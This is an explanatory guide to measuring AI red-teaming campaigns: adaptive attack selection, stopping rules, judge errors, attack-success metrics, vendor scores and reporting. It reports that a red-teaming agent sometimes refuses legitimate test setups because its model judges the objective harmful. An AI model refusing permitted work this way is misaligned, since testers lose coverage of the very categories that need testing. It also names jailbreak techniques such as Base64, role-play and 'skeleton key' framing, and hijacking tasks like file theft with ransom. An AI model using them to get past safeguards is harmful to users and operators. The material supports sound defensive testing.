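The network's learning also carried over to another model. After training against Mistral 7B, the aggressive version succeeded in 25.4% of attempts against Llama 3 70B without further training, compared with 8.8% for random selection. A tester could therefore train the selector on an inexpensive open model before using it on a target with costly calls or strict rate limits. But training directly against Llama 3 70B produced a higher success rate of 45.0%.

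In another test with 400 goals from HarmBench, the aggressive version succeeded on every goal against Mistral 7B and 93.4% against Llama 3 70B within 150 attempts per goal. The best rival, AutoDAN-Turbo, scored 97.6% and 67.2%. The comparison is uneven because the rivals' scores come from an earlier paper, and the 150 attempts don't include the 10,000 the network had already used for training against the same target.

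All three targets are old open models, and each main run took 10 to 12 hours on several graphics processors. The shop has only 100 combinations of vector and converter setting, so it doesn't need a neural network. A program could count the successes for each combination and give more attempts to the better ones. With a resistant target, though, it would have little data to work with. If 1% of attempts succeed, the first 1,000 will produce about ten successes across all 100 combinations.

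As in an adaptive attack, the judge's mistakes can also steer the program towards prompts that don't work. Zymet and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 as the judge in their main runs and acknowledge that it may have produced both false positives and false negatives. A person should check a sample of successes early in the run, before the program has spent most of its budget following the judge's mistakes.

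A change in the overall success rate is hard to interpret because each run divides its attempts among the attack types differently. When retesting after a fix, the team should go back to giving each attack type a fixed share of the attempts.

### When to stop

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a stopping rule for fuzzing from ecology. Ecologists who sample insects in a rainforest want to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a new species. The Good–Turing estimate answers this from the number of species they have seen exactly once, $f_1$, and the number of insects sampled, $n$:

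$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

If many species in a sample of insects have appeared only once, there are probably others left to find. The same reasoning applies to a red-teaming campaign, with attempts in place of insects and findings in place of species. If six findings have each appeared in exactly one of the 250 adaptive conversations, the estimated chance that the next conversation will reveal a new finding is 6/250, or 2.4%.

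That would mean about 42 more conversations, or 420 target calls, to get the next new finding. The shop can decide whether another finding is worth that many calls. If every finding had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, but there could still be more to find.

A low estimate can still leave many findings undiscovered. Böhme also uses a formula called Chao1, which estimates the number of unseen species from those seen once and those seen twice, $f_2$:

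$$\frac{n-1}{n} \times \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

If three findings had appeared exactly twice, this would suggest that the campaign had missed about six more, each rare but possibly serious.

Böhme's example is a week of fuzzing on libjpeg-turbo, a software library for images, in which the fuzzer found no crashes. Each species is a path through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day, that estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million, and the expected wait for a new path had risen from 1.5 minutes to 15.

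*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a later overview, explains that the estimate is still useful in such a case because it serves as an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose an error. This works because the fuzzer counts harmless paths as well as crashes, and a new crash would also be a new path. If a campaign counts only successful attacks and has had none, its estimate is zero, which isn't a useful upper limit. A more cautious calculation is that 250 independent attempts, each with a 1.2% chance of success, would still all fail about 5% of the time.

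The Good–Turing estimate assumes all attempts come from the same distribution. Conversations with the same attacker model, settings and goals may roughly meet this assumption if the attacker starts each one without memory of the others. The assumption fails if the attacker learns from earlier conversations or a program keeps changing the mix. Böhme found that the estimate worked reasonably well even for a fuzzer that adapts, but that fuzzer generated millions of inputs and changed more slowly as the run went on. A campaign of 250 conversations may be too short for its changes to slow in that way.

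The estimate also doesn't cover attacks that the campaign didn't run. Böhme compares this to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. For the same reason, the tester should calculate the estimate separately for each attack type. If the shop divided its six findings from conversations by all 5,250 signature and adaptive attempts, the estimate would fall from 2.4% to about 0.1%, although the shop would have learned nothing more about the conversations.

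The estimate also depends on how the tester groups successes. If every new wording counts as a new finding, almost every finding will appear exactly once and the estimate will stay high. But if all leaks of customer data count as one finding, the estimate may fall to zero while several separate weaknesses remain. The tester should set the grouping rule before the run.

Repeated checking is another problem, because a tester who recalculates the estimate after every ten attempts and stops as soon as it looks low is likely to stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a limit that remains valid however often the tester checks it.

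Their method works like a bet that the remaining chance of a new failure is below a chosen level, say 5%. In a simplified version, the tester starts with $1. Each attempt without a new failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and each new failure multiplies it by 0.05. If the true chance is still 5% or more, the bet is at best fair, so the money has no more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The tester can stop when it reaches that amount, which takes 62 attempts in a row without a new failure, or 127 for a level of 2.4%. The full method averages many bets of different sizes and starting times, so that a burst of early failures doesn't delay the result too much.

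The method can require many attempts when there are many rare failures. Li and colleagues tested it on records of real coding-agent sessions, which they had sorted into 538 kinds of failure. It needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of finding a new kind was below 10%. One version that allowed for an unreliable judge needed only 896 correct labels, but 8,943 sessions to make up for the judge's errors.

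These sessions were ordinary use, so the result describes failures that users would meet. A campaign's attempts are attacks, so a rate of 2.4% among them does not carry over to customers' conversations. Li and colleagues also warn that their limit ignores how serious a failure is. At 2.4%, a shop may reasonably stop looking for new ways to get a rude reply but keep looking for new ways to get refunds.

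### An agent that chose the mix

The tester can also leave the choice of attacks to an AI agent. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes one from the security company Dreadnode. The user states an objective in ordinary language, and the agent selects from more than 45 attacks and 450 transforms (Dreadnode's term for converters and framings), writes a script, runs it and reports the findings. It also keeps earlier results during a session, so the user can chain attacks by asking for a multi-turn attack after single-turn ones fail.

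In a May 2026 case study, the agent attacked Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, with 68 goals concerning harmful content and bias. It used three attacks: TAP, Crescendo and Graph of Attacks with Pruning, which refines prompts similarly to TAP. The five transform settings were Base64, a change of language, a role-play wrapper, "skeleton key" (a framing that tells the model to set its safety rules aside) and no transform. The agent completed 674 attacks, with 7,727 individual trials, in about three hours, without the user writing any code.

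The mix was narrow because all three attacks are adaptive. The agent stacked transforms on this one attack type and ran no operational tests. Testing every combination of the 68 goals, three attacks and five settings would have required 1,020 attacks, so at least a third of the combinations are missing. This makes the results for the transforms hard to compare. Attacks with Base64 succeeded 75% of the time and those with no transform 80%, but the two groups may have covered different goals.

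The reported success rate of 85% is also generous. It matches 573 findings out of 674 attacks, but the same results list only 401 full jailbreaks (59.5%), along with 20 cases of partial compliance and 253 refusals. The number of full and partial successes, 421, equals the number of findings with medium severity or higher, so the 152 low-severity findings were probably refusals that the program counted as successes. Without them, the rate would be about 62%. Kimi K2 served as both attacker and judge, so any blind spot it has could have affected both the attacks and the scores.

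Meta released Llama Scout in April 2025, and Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that the result is weak evidence about current frontier models. The three hours of testing also covered only a small part of the agent's catalogue. Dheekonda and colleagues estimate that a comprehensive test would take days.

The study doesn't show that the agent chose well, either. Dheekonda and colleagues did not compare its choices with experts' choices or run a fixed mix of attacks on the same goals. A random selection of attacks might have done nearly as well against such a weak target. The agent's safety training can also distort the mix. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes refuses to set up a legitimate test because its underlying model classifies the objective as harmful. A campaign could then lack attempts in the categories that most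 need testing, so the user should compare the list of completed attacks with the original goals.

The paper also prints harmful outputs from Llama Scout, including working attack code. Dheekonda confirmed that he had not coordinated disclosure with Meta before publication and said the work was mainly for awareness and research. He also had not checked whether later versions of the model resist the same attacks. Telling Meta first would have given it a chance to respond before the examples became public. A shop that finds a weakness in a rented model should report it to the provider before sharing the prompts.

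The script may be the agent's most useful output for the shop. The user can inspect it, add the missing attack types and set a minimum number of attempts for each goal. The shop can then save the edited script and rerun it after a repair, without letting the agent choose a new mix.

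## Scoring the attacks and reading the results together

When the campaign against the shop's 50 goals finishes, the tester has 5,000 replies to signature attacks, 250 conversations from adaptive attacks, and a smaller set of status codes, costs and encryption settings. No single rule can identify the failures in all of these, so the tester needs several success checks, some of which are wrong far more often than others.

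### Programs, judges and measurements

For the refund and address goals, a program can check the payments table or search for the planted street name. These checks take little compute and return the same result every time. A log of tool calls is weaker evidence than the table, because the agent may have requested a refund that the payment service then rejected.

*GreyZone* (2026), which follows attacks on complete agent applications, warns against counting a tool call or a cooperative reply as a success. In one of its cases, Promptfoo used an application's diagnostic messages to improve its request but never obtained the target credential. In another, an agent rejected a request, then later accepted a claim of authorisation and contacted a second agent. The records showed that confidential values had crossed the boundary set for the test. *GreyZone* recommends checking the outcome against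 a written criterion and keeping a trace of the steps that led to it, which also helps whoever has to find the fault.

Automated test scenarios can contain mistakes as well. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), counts an agent as hijacked only if it completes the attacker's planted task. CAISI staff used the AgentDojo benchmark and had to fix various bugs in its standard scenarios. A tester can catch some such bugs before the campaign by running each check on one staged success and one staged failure.

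Operational tests need only a measurement and a limit that the shop chose beforehand.

Scoring an attack that aims for certain content, such as an improper promise, usually requires a judge. Some researchers instead use keyword matching because it is cheaper, but it counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that this can greatly overstate an attack's success. They translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three small open models. Keyword matching gave the attack a success rate of 96.0%, while a judge model that looked for specific and convincing answers gave it 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the final replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

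### How often judges are wrong

A judge model can detect that a translation isn't an answer, but judge models also disagree with each other. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight automated checks on the same 1,040 replies from Llama 2 and Llama 3, including keyword matching, classifiers and judge models with different instructions. One of the researchers also labelled every reply by hand and found success rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. The automated checks gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%.

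The eight checks unanimously rejected 918 replies and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that people had labeled as successful attacks. Most replies are plain refusals, so a judge can agree with people on most of them and still be unreliable on the few that determine the success rate.

The choice of classifier could change which model looked safer. HarmBench's classifier scored Llama 2 as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9% for Llama 3), partly because it missed many replies to requests for fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation classifier scored Llama 3 as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5% for Llama 2), largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The human labels showed little difference between the models, but they came from one person, and someone else might have labeled some replies differently.

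The success rate also depends on the cutoff. One judge scored replies from 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only a 5 gave 1.3%. Many researchers also don't define harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own.

Accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge when successes are rare. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six evaluators on two sets of human-labeled replies. On the harder set, which left out refusals, the judge from JailbreakBench matched the human labels on 85.5% of replies, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were successes. Huang and colleagues tested another judge, JailbreakRadar, on the same set. It flagged 98.63% of the successes, but only 29.09% of the replies it flagged were successes.

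The best evaluator in Mu's comparison was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each one. It wrongly marked 5.8% of the failed attacks in one set as successful, and 3.9% in the other. JADES's developers created the first set, so its lead there may partly reflect assumptions shared by the evaluator and the data, but it also ranked first on the other set.

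*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse performance, with judges doing little better than chance on average when compared with 6,642 human labels. The human labellers saw only replies that one judge had already flagged, so the data contain hardly any of the easy refusals that a judge gets right. The result is therefore a poor guide to a judge's accuracy over a whole campaign. It is very relevant to a tester who plans to confirm one judge's flags with another, because those are the replies on which the judges did badly. Judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a majority vote isn't a safe substitute for reading the replies.

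The same paper shows that many attempts can exploit a judge by accident. Best-of-N sends many slightly altered copies of a prompt, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

### Rates per attempt and per goal

Even with a perfect judge, "attack success rate" can mean several things. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives two common definitions. One averages success over all attempts. The other, ASR@k, is the share of goals that an attack broke at least once within $k$ attempts. A rate reported "per goal" is an ASR@k even if the report doesn't mention $k$. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures an attack's reliability with a stricter rule that counts a goal only if all $k$ attempts succeed.

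Suppose a tester makes five attempts at each of four goals. All five succeed on the first goal, one succeeds on the second, and none succeed on the other two. The success rate per attempt is 6 out of 20, or 30%. ASR@5 is 50%, and the strict rule gives 25%.

ASR@k rises with $k$ even if the attack gets no better. For example, an independent 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. That calculation works for a single goal whose chance is known, but it can't convert an average rate per attempt into ASR@k, because the chance of success differs between goals. If each of 100 goals has a 1% chance, ASR@100 will also be about 63%. If the attack always succeeds on one goal and never on the other 99, the average is still 1% per attempt, but ASR@100 is only 1%.

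Real targets lie between these extremes. CAISI tried five hijacking tasks against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per attack and 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, five attempts would have reached 98%, so some attacks must have had a much lower chance than the average, or none at all. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a theory of this growth, in which the share of unbroken goals falls slowly with $k$ under a weak attack and exponentially under a strong one.

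Repeating a harmful request can get a model to comply without any jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 50 plainly worded harmful requests, and none succeeded when they sampled one reply per request. When they sampled 100, their judge model counted 50% of the requests as successful, and keyword matching counted all of them. The true figure may be below 50%, because some replies were incoherent or irrelevant and scoring each request by its worst reply gives the judge 100 chances to make a mistake. The result is still a good reason to resend a few plain requests many times before concluding that a model refuses them.

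### When two success rates are comparable

Researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing two success rates supports a conclusion about safety only if both estimate the same kind of quantity and the success check measures that quantity well.

Their main example is a published comparison of GCG with Generation Exploitation, which changes the settings that control randomness in a model's replies. GCG scored 31% and Generation Exploitation scored 89%. But GCG got one reply per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392 and kept the most promising. An attack with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies about 98% of the time, so the two percentages can't show which method is better.

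Chouldechova and colleagues also retested 160 plain requests from a large study of jailbreaks. The study had reported a 31% success rate for these requests on Llama 2 with one reply each. When they generated 50 replies to each request at a very high randomness setting, the rate rose to 83%. The study's best jailbreak had scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The judges weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the jailbreak's apparent success came from the number of attempts.

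Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model that answered the other nine would have looked less safe.

The judge's errors can also make one target look safer than another when both are equally vulnerable. Suppose half the attacks on assistant A and half the attacks on assistant B succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of each assistant's replies correctly. If it flags 76% of the successes against A and 16% of the failures, the measured success rate will be 46%. If it flags 90% of the successes against B and 30% of the failures, the measured rate will be 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each target and each attack method.

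Changing the budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the open model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that rewrites the request beat a fixed science-fiction template by 32 percentage points. They then cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one and gave the template five replies instead of one, so that each had at most five candidate replies. With these budgets, the template led by 50 points.

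Chance alone can produce a sizeable gap in a small test. *AMT-X* (2026) ran the same 42 multi-turn attacks three times, and the rate of full successes varied by 12 percentage points, or about five attacks. Its headline rates of 97.6% to 100% include partial successes, which may give attackers little they can use.

The shop's task is easier than most researchers' because it mainly wants to compare its assistant before and after a repair, so it can keep the goals, the number of attempts, the judge and the target's settings the same. Comparing signature attacks with adaptive ones within one campaign is harder.

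### Reading the worked campaign

The judge flags 40 of the shop's 5,000 signature attempts and 25 of its 250 adaptive ones. Suppose earlier checks showed that the judge catches 90% of real successes (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.5% of failed attempts (its false-positive rate). If $p$ is the true success rate and $q$ is the share of attempts that the judge flags, then on average

$$q = 0.9\,p + 0.005\,(1-p)$$

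Solving for $p$ gives the correction formula:

$$p = \frac{q-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity}-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

For the signature attacks, $q$ is 0.8%, so

$$p = \frac{0.008-0.005}{0.9-0.005} \approx 0.34\%$$

That is about 17 real successes in 5,000 attempts. The judge would catch about 15 of them and add about 25 false flags. For the adaptive attacks, $q$ is 10% and $p$ is about 10.6%, or 27 successes in 250 attempts. The judge would catch about 24 of them and add one false flag. About 38% of the judge's signature flags are correct, compared with 96% of its adaptive flags, because it has far more failed signature attempts to misjudge.

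A false-positive rate of 0.5% is optimistic compared with the rates Mu measured, although a campaign against a resistant target produces mostly plain refusals, which are easier to grade. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared its judge with human labels on 279 replies. The judge wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless replies (9.6%) and missed 18 of 122 violations (14.8%). At a false-positive rate of 9.6%, a target that resisted all 5,000 signature attempts would appear to have failed about 480 times.

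The correction is also sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate when successes are rare. If the shop's judge had a false-positive rate of 0.8% instead of 0.5%, all 40 signature flags could be false. The shop would need thousands of replies with known labels to tell these rates apart. One false flag in a sample of 200 harmless replies is compatible with a true rate from nearly zero to almost 3%.

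For the adaptive attacks, the 0.5% false-flag rate has to apply to a whole conversation. If the judge grades each of ten replies separately, with a 0.5% chance of a false flag each time, the chance of at least one false flag in the conversation is about 4.9%, and about 11 of the 25 flags would be false.

With only 65 flags, the shop can avoid most of this uncertainty by reading them all. At three minutes each, that takes a little over three hours. Suppose the reviewer confirms 15 signature successes and 24 adaptive ones, in line with the estimates. The signature successes broke 8 of the 50 goals and the adaptive ones broke 15. Six goals appear in both groups, so the campaign broke 8 + 15 − 6 = 17 goals.

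| | Signature | Adaptive | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 5,000 | 250 | 5,250 |
| Attempts per goal | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| Flags from the judge | 40 (0.8%) | 25 (10%) | 65 (1.2%) |
| Confirmed successes | 15 (0.3%) | 24 (9.6%) | 39 (0.7%) |
| Goals broken, out of 50 | 8 (16%) | 15 (30%) | 17 (34%) |

Attackers reached a third of the goals, so the pooled flag rate of 1.2% makes the assistant look safer than it is. The rate is low mostly because the shop sent 20 times as many signature attempts as adaptive ones. Another 5,000 old prompts that all failed would lower it to about 0.6% without making the assistant any less vulnerable.

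The figures per goal are better, but they aren't a fair comparison of the attack types either. The signature attacks' 16% is an ASR@100, while the adaptive attacks' 30% is an ASR@5 with up to ten turns per attempt. The shop can say that the signature attacks broke two goals that the adaptive attacks missed, and the adaptive attacks broke nine that the signature attacks missed. The overlap was large, as in AutoPI's tests. If the two types had succeeded independently, only two or three goals would have been broken by both.

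Seventeen is probably an undercount, since the judge misses one success in ten. There would then be about four real successes among the 5,185 unflagged attempts, and a random sample of 200 would have only about a 15% chance of including one. The reader would do better to check replies that the judge scored just below the cutoff, and any unflagged attempt where the agent called a sensitive tool.

### Why operational results stay separate

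Suppose that in the operational tests, three of the 1,000 fuzzing inputs crash the same piece of code, five of the 100 expensive requests exceed the shop's cost limit, and the TLS check shows that the server accepts an older version. Adding these nine failures and 1,101 attempts to the total would lower the pooled rate from 1.24% to 1.17%, even though the shop would know about three more faults.

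Giving each attack type equal weight wouldn't help, because a single TLS scan would then count as much as 5,000 prompts. The percentages also measure different things. From three crashes in 1,000 random inputs, the shop learns almost nothing about how often an attacker could crash the service, because an attacker who knew the right input would send it every time. For each operational test, the report should give the measured value, the limit and the result, for example "highest cost 18 times the ordinary amount, limit 5, failed".

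### CASI and the appeal of one number

Vendors also complain that success rates treat every successful attack as equally serious. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards* points out that getting past a bicycle lock is not the same as compromising nuclear launch codes. F5's alternative is CASI, which CalypsoAI created as the CalypsoAI Security Index and F5 now calls the Comprehensive AI Security Index.

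CalypsoAI's *Securing Generative AI* (2025) lists three inputs to the score. Severity is the impact of a successful attack, complexity is the sophistication the attack needs, and the defensive breaking point identifies the weakest link in the model's defences. F5 defines the breaking point as the path of least resistance and the minimum computing resources for a successful attack, while another CalypsoAI page describes it as how quickly, and under what conditions, a model's alignment collapses. These three definitions are related but describe different measurements.

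Both kinds of weighting make sense. The shop should care more about a false refund than a rude reply, and more about a weakness that anyone can exploit with one sentence than about one that takes a trained attacker model and thousands of attempts. Weighting by effort needs care, though, because if a long search produces a prompt that works nearly every time, later attackers can paste it without repeating the search.

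A single score leaves out most of what the shop needs to make repairs. If an index simply added up the severity of every failure, an assistant with 20 failures of severity 1 and another with two failures of severity 10 would both score 20, but the first might need a better filter and the second an urgent change to its refund code. CASI is more elaborate, but CalypsoAI describes it as proprietary, and neither company's account gives the weights. A customer therefore can't work out the failures from the score or test whether different weights would change a ranking.

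Severity also depends on the application, which a public leaderboard can't account for. The record of a campaign run in F5's tool has a field for a CASI score. If that score uses the campaign's severity values and the shop leaves them all at 1, as in F5's samples, the severity weighting won't affect the score.

CalypsoAI reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 scored competitively on CASI but failed against more persistent agentic attacks. F5 therefore publishes a separate Agentic Resistance Score, from 0 to 100, which combines how sophisticated an attacker has to be, how long the system resists, and whether failed attacks reveal anything useful about its defences. This score can also hide differences, though on a smaller scale. A system that resists for a long time but leaks details of its filters could score the same as one that leaks nothing but is breached sooner.

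F5 has a commercial interest in these scores because it sells both the red-teaming product and the guardrails that a customer might buy after seeing a low score. It also designs the tests and publishes the rankings. The leaderboard's introduction ends with an offer of F5 AI Red Team, and F5's press material quotes an analyst who presents the metrics and the tools for constraining AI as parts of one offer. This commercial interest doesn't make the scores wrong, and the objection to plain success rates is sound. A buyer can reasonably use CASI to draw up a shortlist of models, then ask F5 for the underlying failures and run its own attack goals against the finished application.

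### What the report should contain

The 39 confirmed successes come from a smaller number of problems. If nine attacks used different stories to obtain customer B's address, and all nine worked because the order lookup returns other customers' records, they count as one finding. A practical rule is to group successes that the same repair should stop, and to split the group later if the repair stops only some of them. The shop might end up with 11 findings from its prompt attacks and three from its operational tests.

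Wei and colleagues score each finding by severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. Novelty interests researchers but matters less to a shop, which can lose just as much money to a known attack. Reproducibility is easy to add. The tester resends each successful prompt 20 times and reports how often it works, which also gives the developers a baseline for the retest.

The report should rank findings first by consequence, then by frequency. The 57% average in CAISI's tests covered tasks as different as sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger and stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The theft had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that developers should still take it seriously. Downloading and running a malicious script was both likely to succeed and very damaging, so it would rank near the top.

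The first page of the shop's report might contain a table like this one:

| Finding | Evidence | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The order lookup returns other customers' addresses | The planted street name appeared in 9 replies | The developers of the lookup code |
| The assistant promises prices below the listed one | A person confirmed 6 replies; the best prompt worked in 7 of 20 resends | The developers, with a price check in code; the owner of the system prompt can reduce the risk sooner |
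| One control character crashes the service | 3 fuzzing inputs, matched with the server log | The software engineers |
| A single request can cost 18 times the ordinary amount | The provider's usage record; the shop's limit is 5 | The developers who set the output limit |
| The server accepts TLS 1.2 | The handshake test | The hosting company, if the shop decides to stop supporting older devices |

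Each line needs an owner because the people who can fix these faults rarely work together. A security team that receives the whole list may try to fix the address leak by rewording the system prompt, but a lasting fix requires an access check in the code.

The shop also has to report how uncertain its totals are. If the 50 goals were a random sample of everything an attacker might want, breaking 17 would mean the true share was plausibly between about 22% and 48%. But the shop chose the goals itself, so it should report "17 of these 50" and avoid claims about all possible goals. A second run would probably break a slightly different set of goals.

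Results without any failures need the same caution. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly such a result favours a lower rate of harmful replies. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful replies, the odds that the true rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of almost 14, but the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. The result is therefore good evidence about common failures but provides almost none about rare ones, which may be the most serious.

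A high success rate can also be uninformative. Kaur points out that if an attack breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, its success does little to help a tester tell which kind they have. The shop can partly check for this by running the same adaptive attack against a second assistant that it already considers well protected. If the attack also achieves about 15 of the 50 goals there, the shop should still fix the flaws it found, but the total doesn't show that its own assistant is unusually weak.

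Someone who reads the report in six months will need to know exactly what the tester ran. Wan and colleagues recommend stating the criterion for harm and reporting the judge's instructions, model version and cutoff. They also suggest trying a second evaluator when comparing models or attacks. The shop should also report the date, the target's version and settings, the attack pack, the attacker model, the number of attempts per goal and how many ended in errors.

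Finally, the report should list what the campaign left out. The shop's campaign had no load test and no attacks through images, product reviews or supplier descriptions. It used only one language besides the original, and it ran on a staging copy with invented customers. It also didn't check whether an instruction planted in one session could take effect in the next. Each omission should come with a reason, such as "no image uploads in this version", so that the shop knows which gaps to close when the assistant changes.
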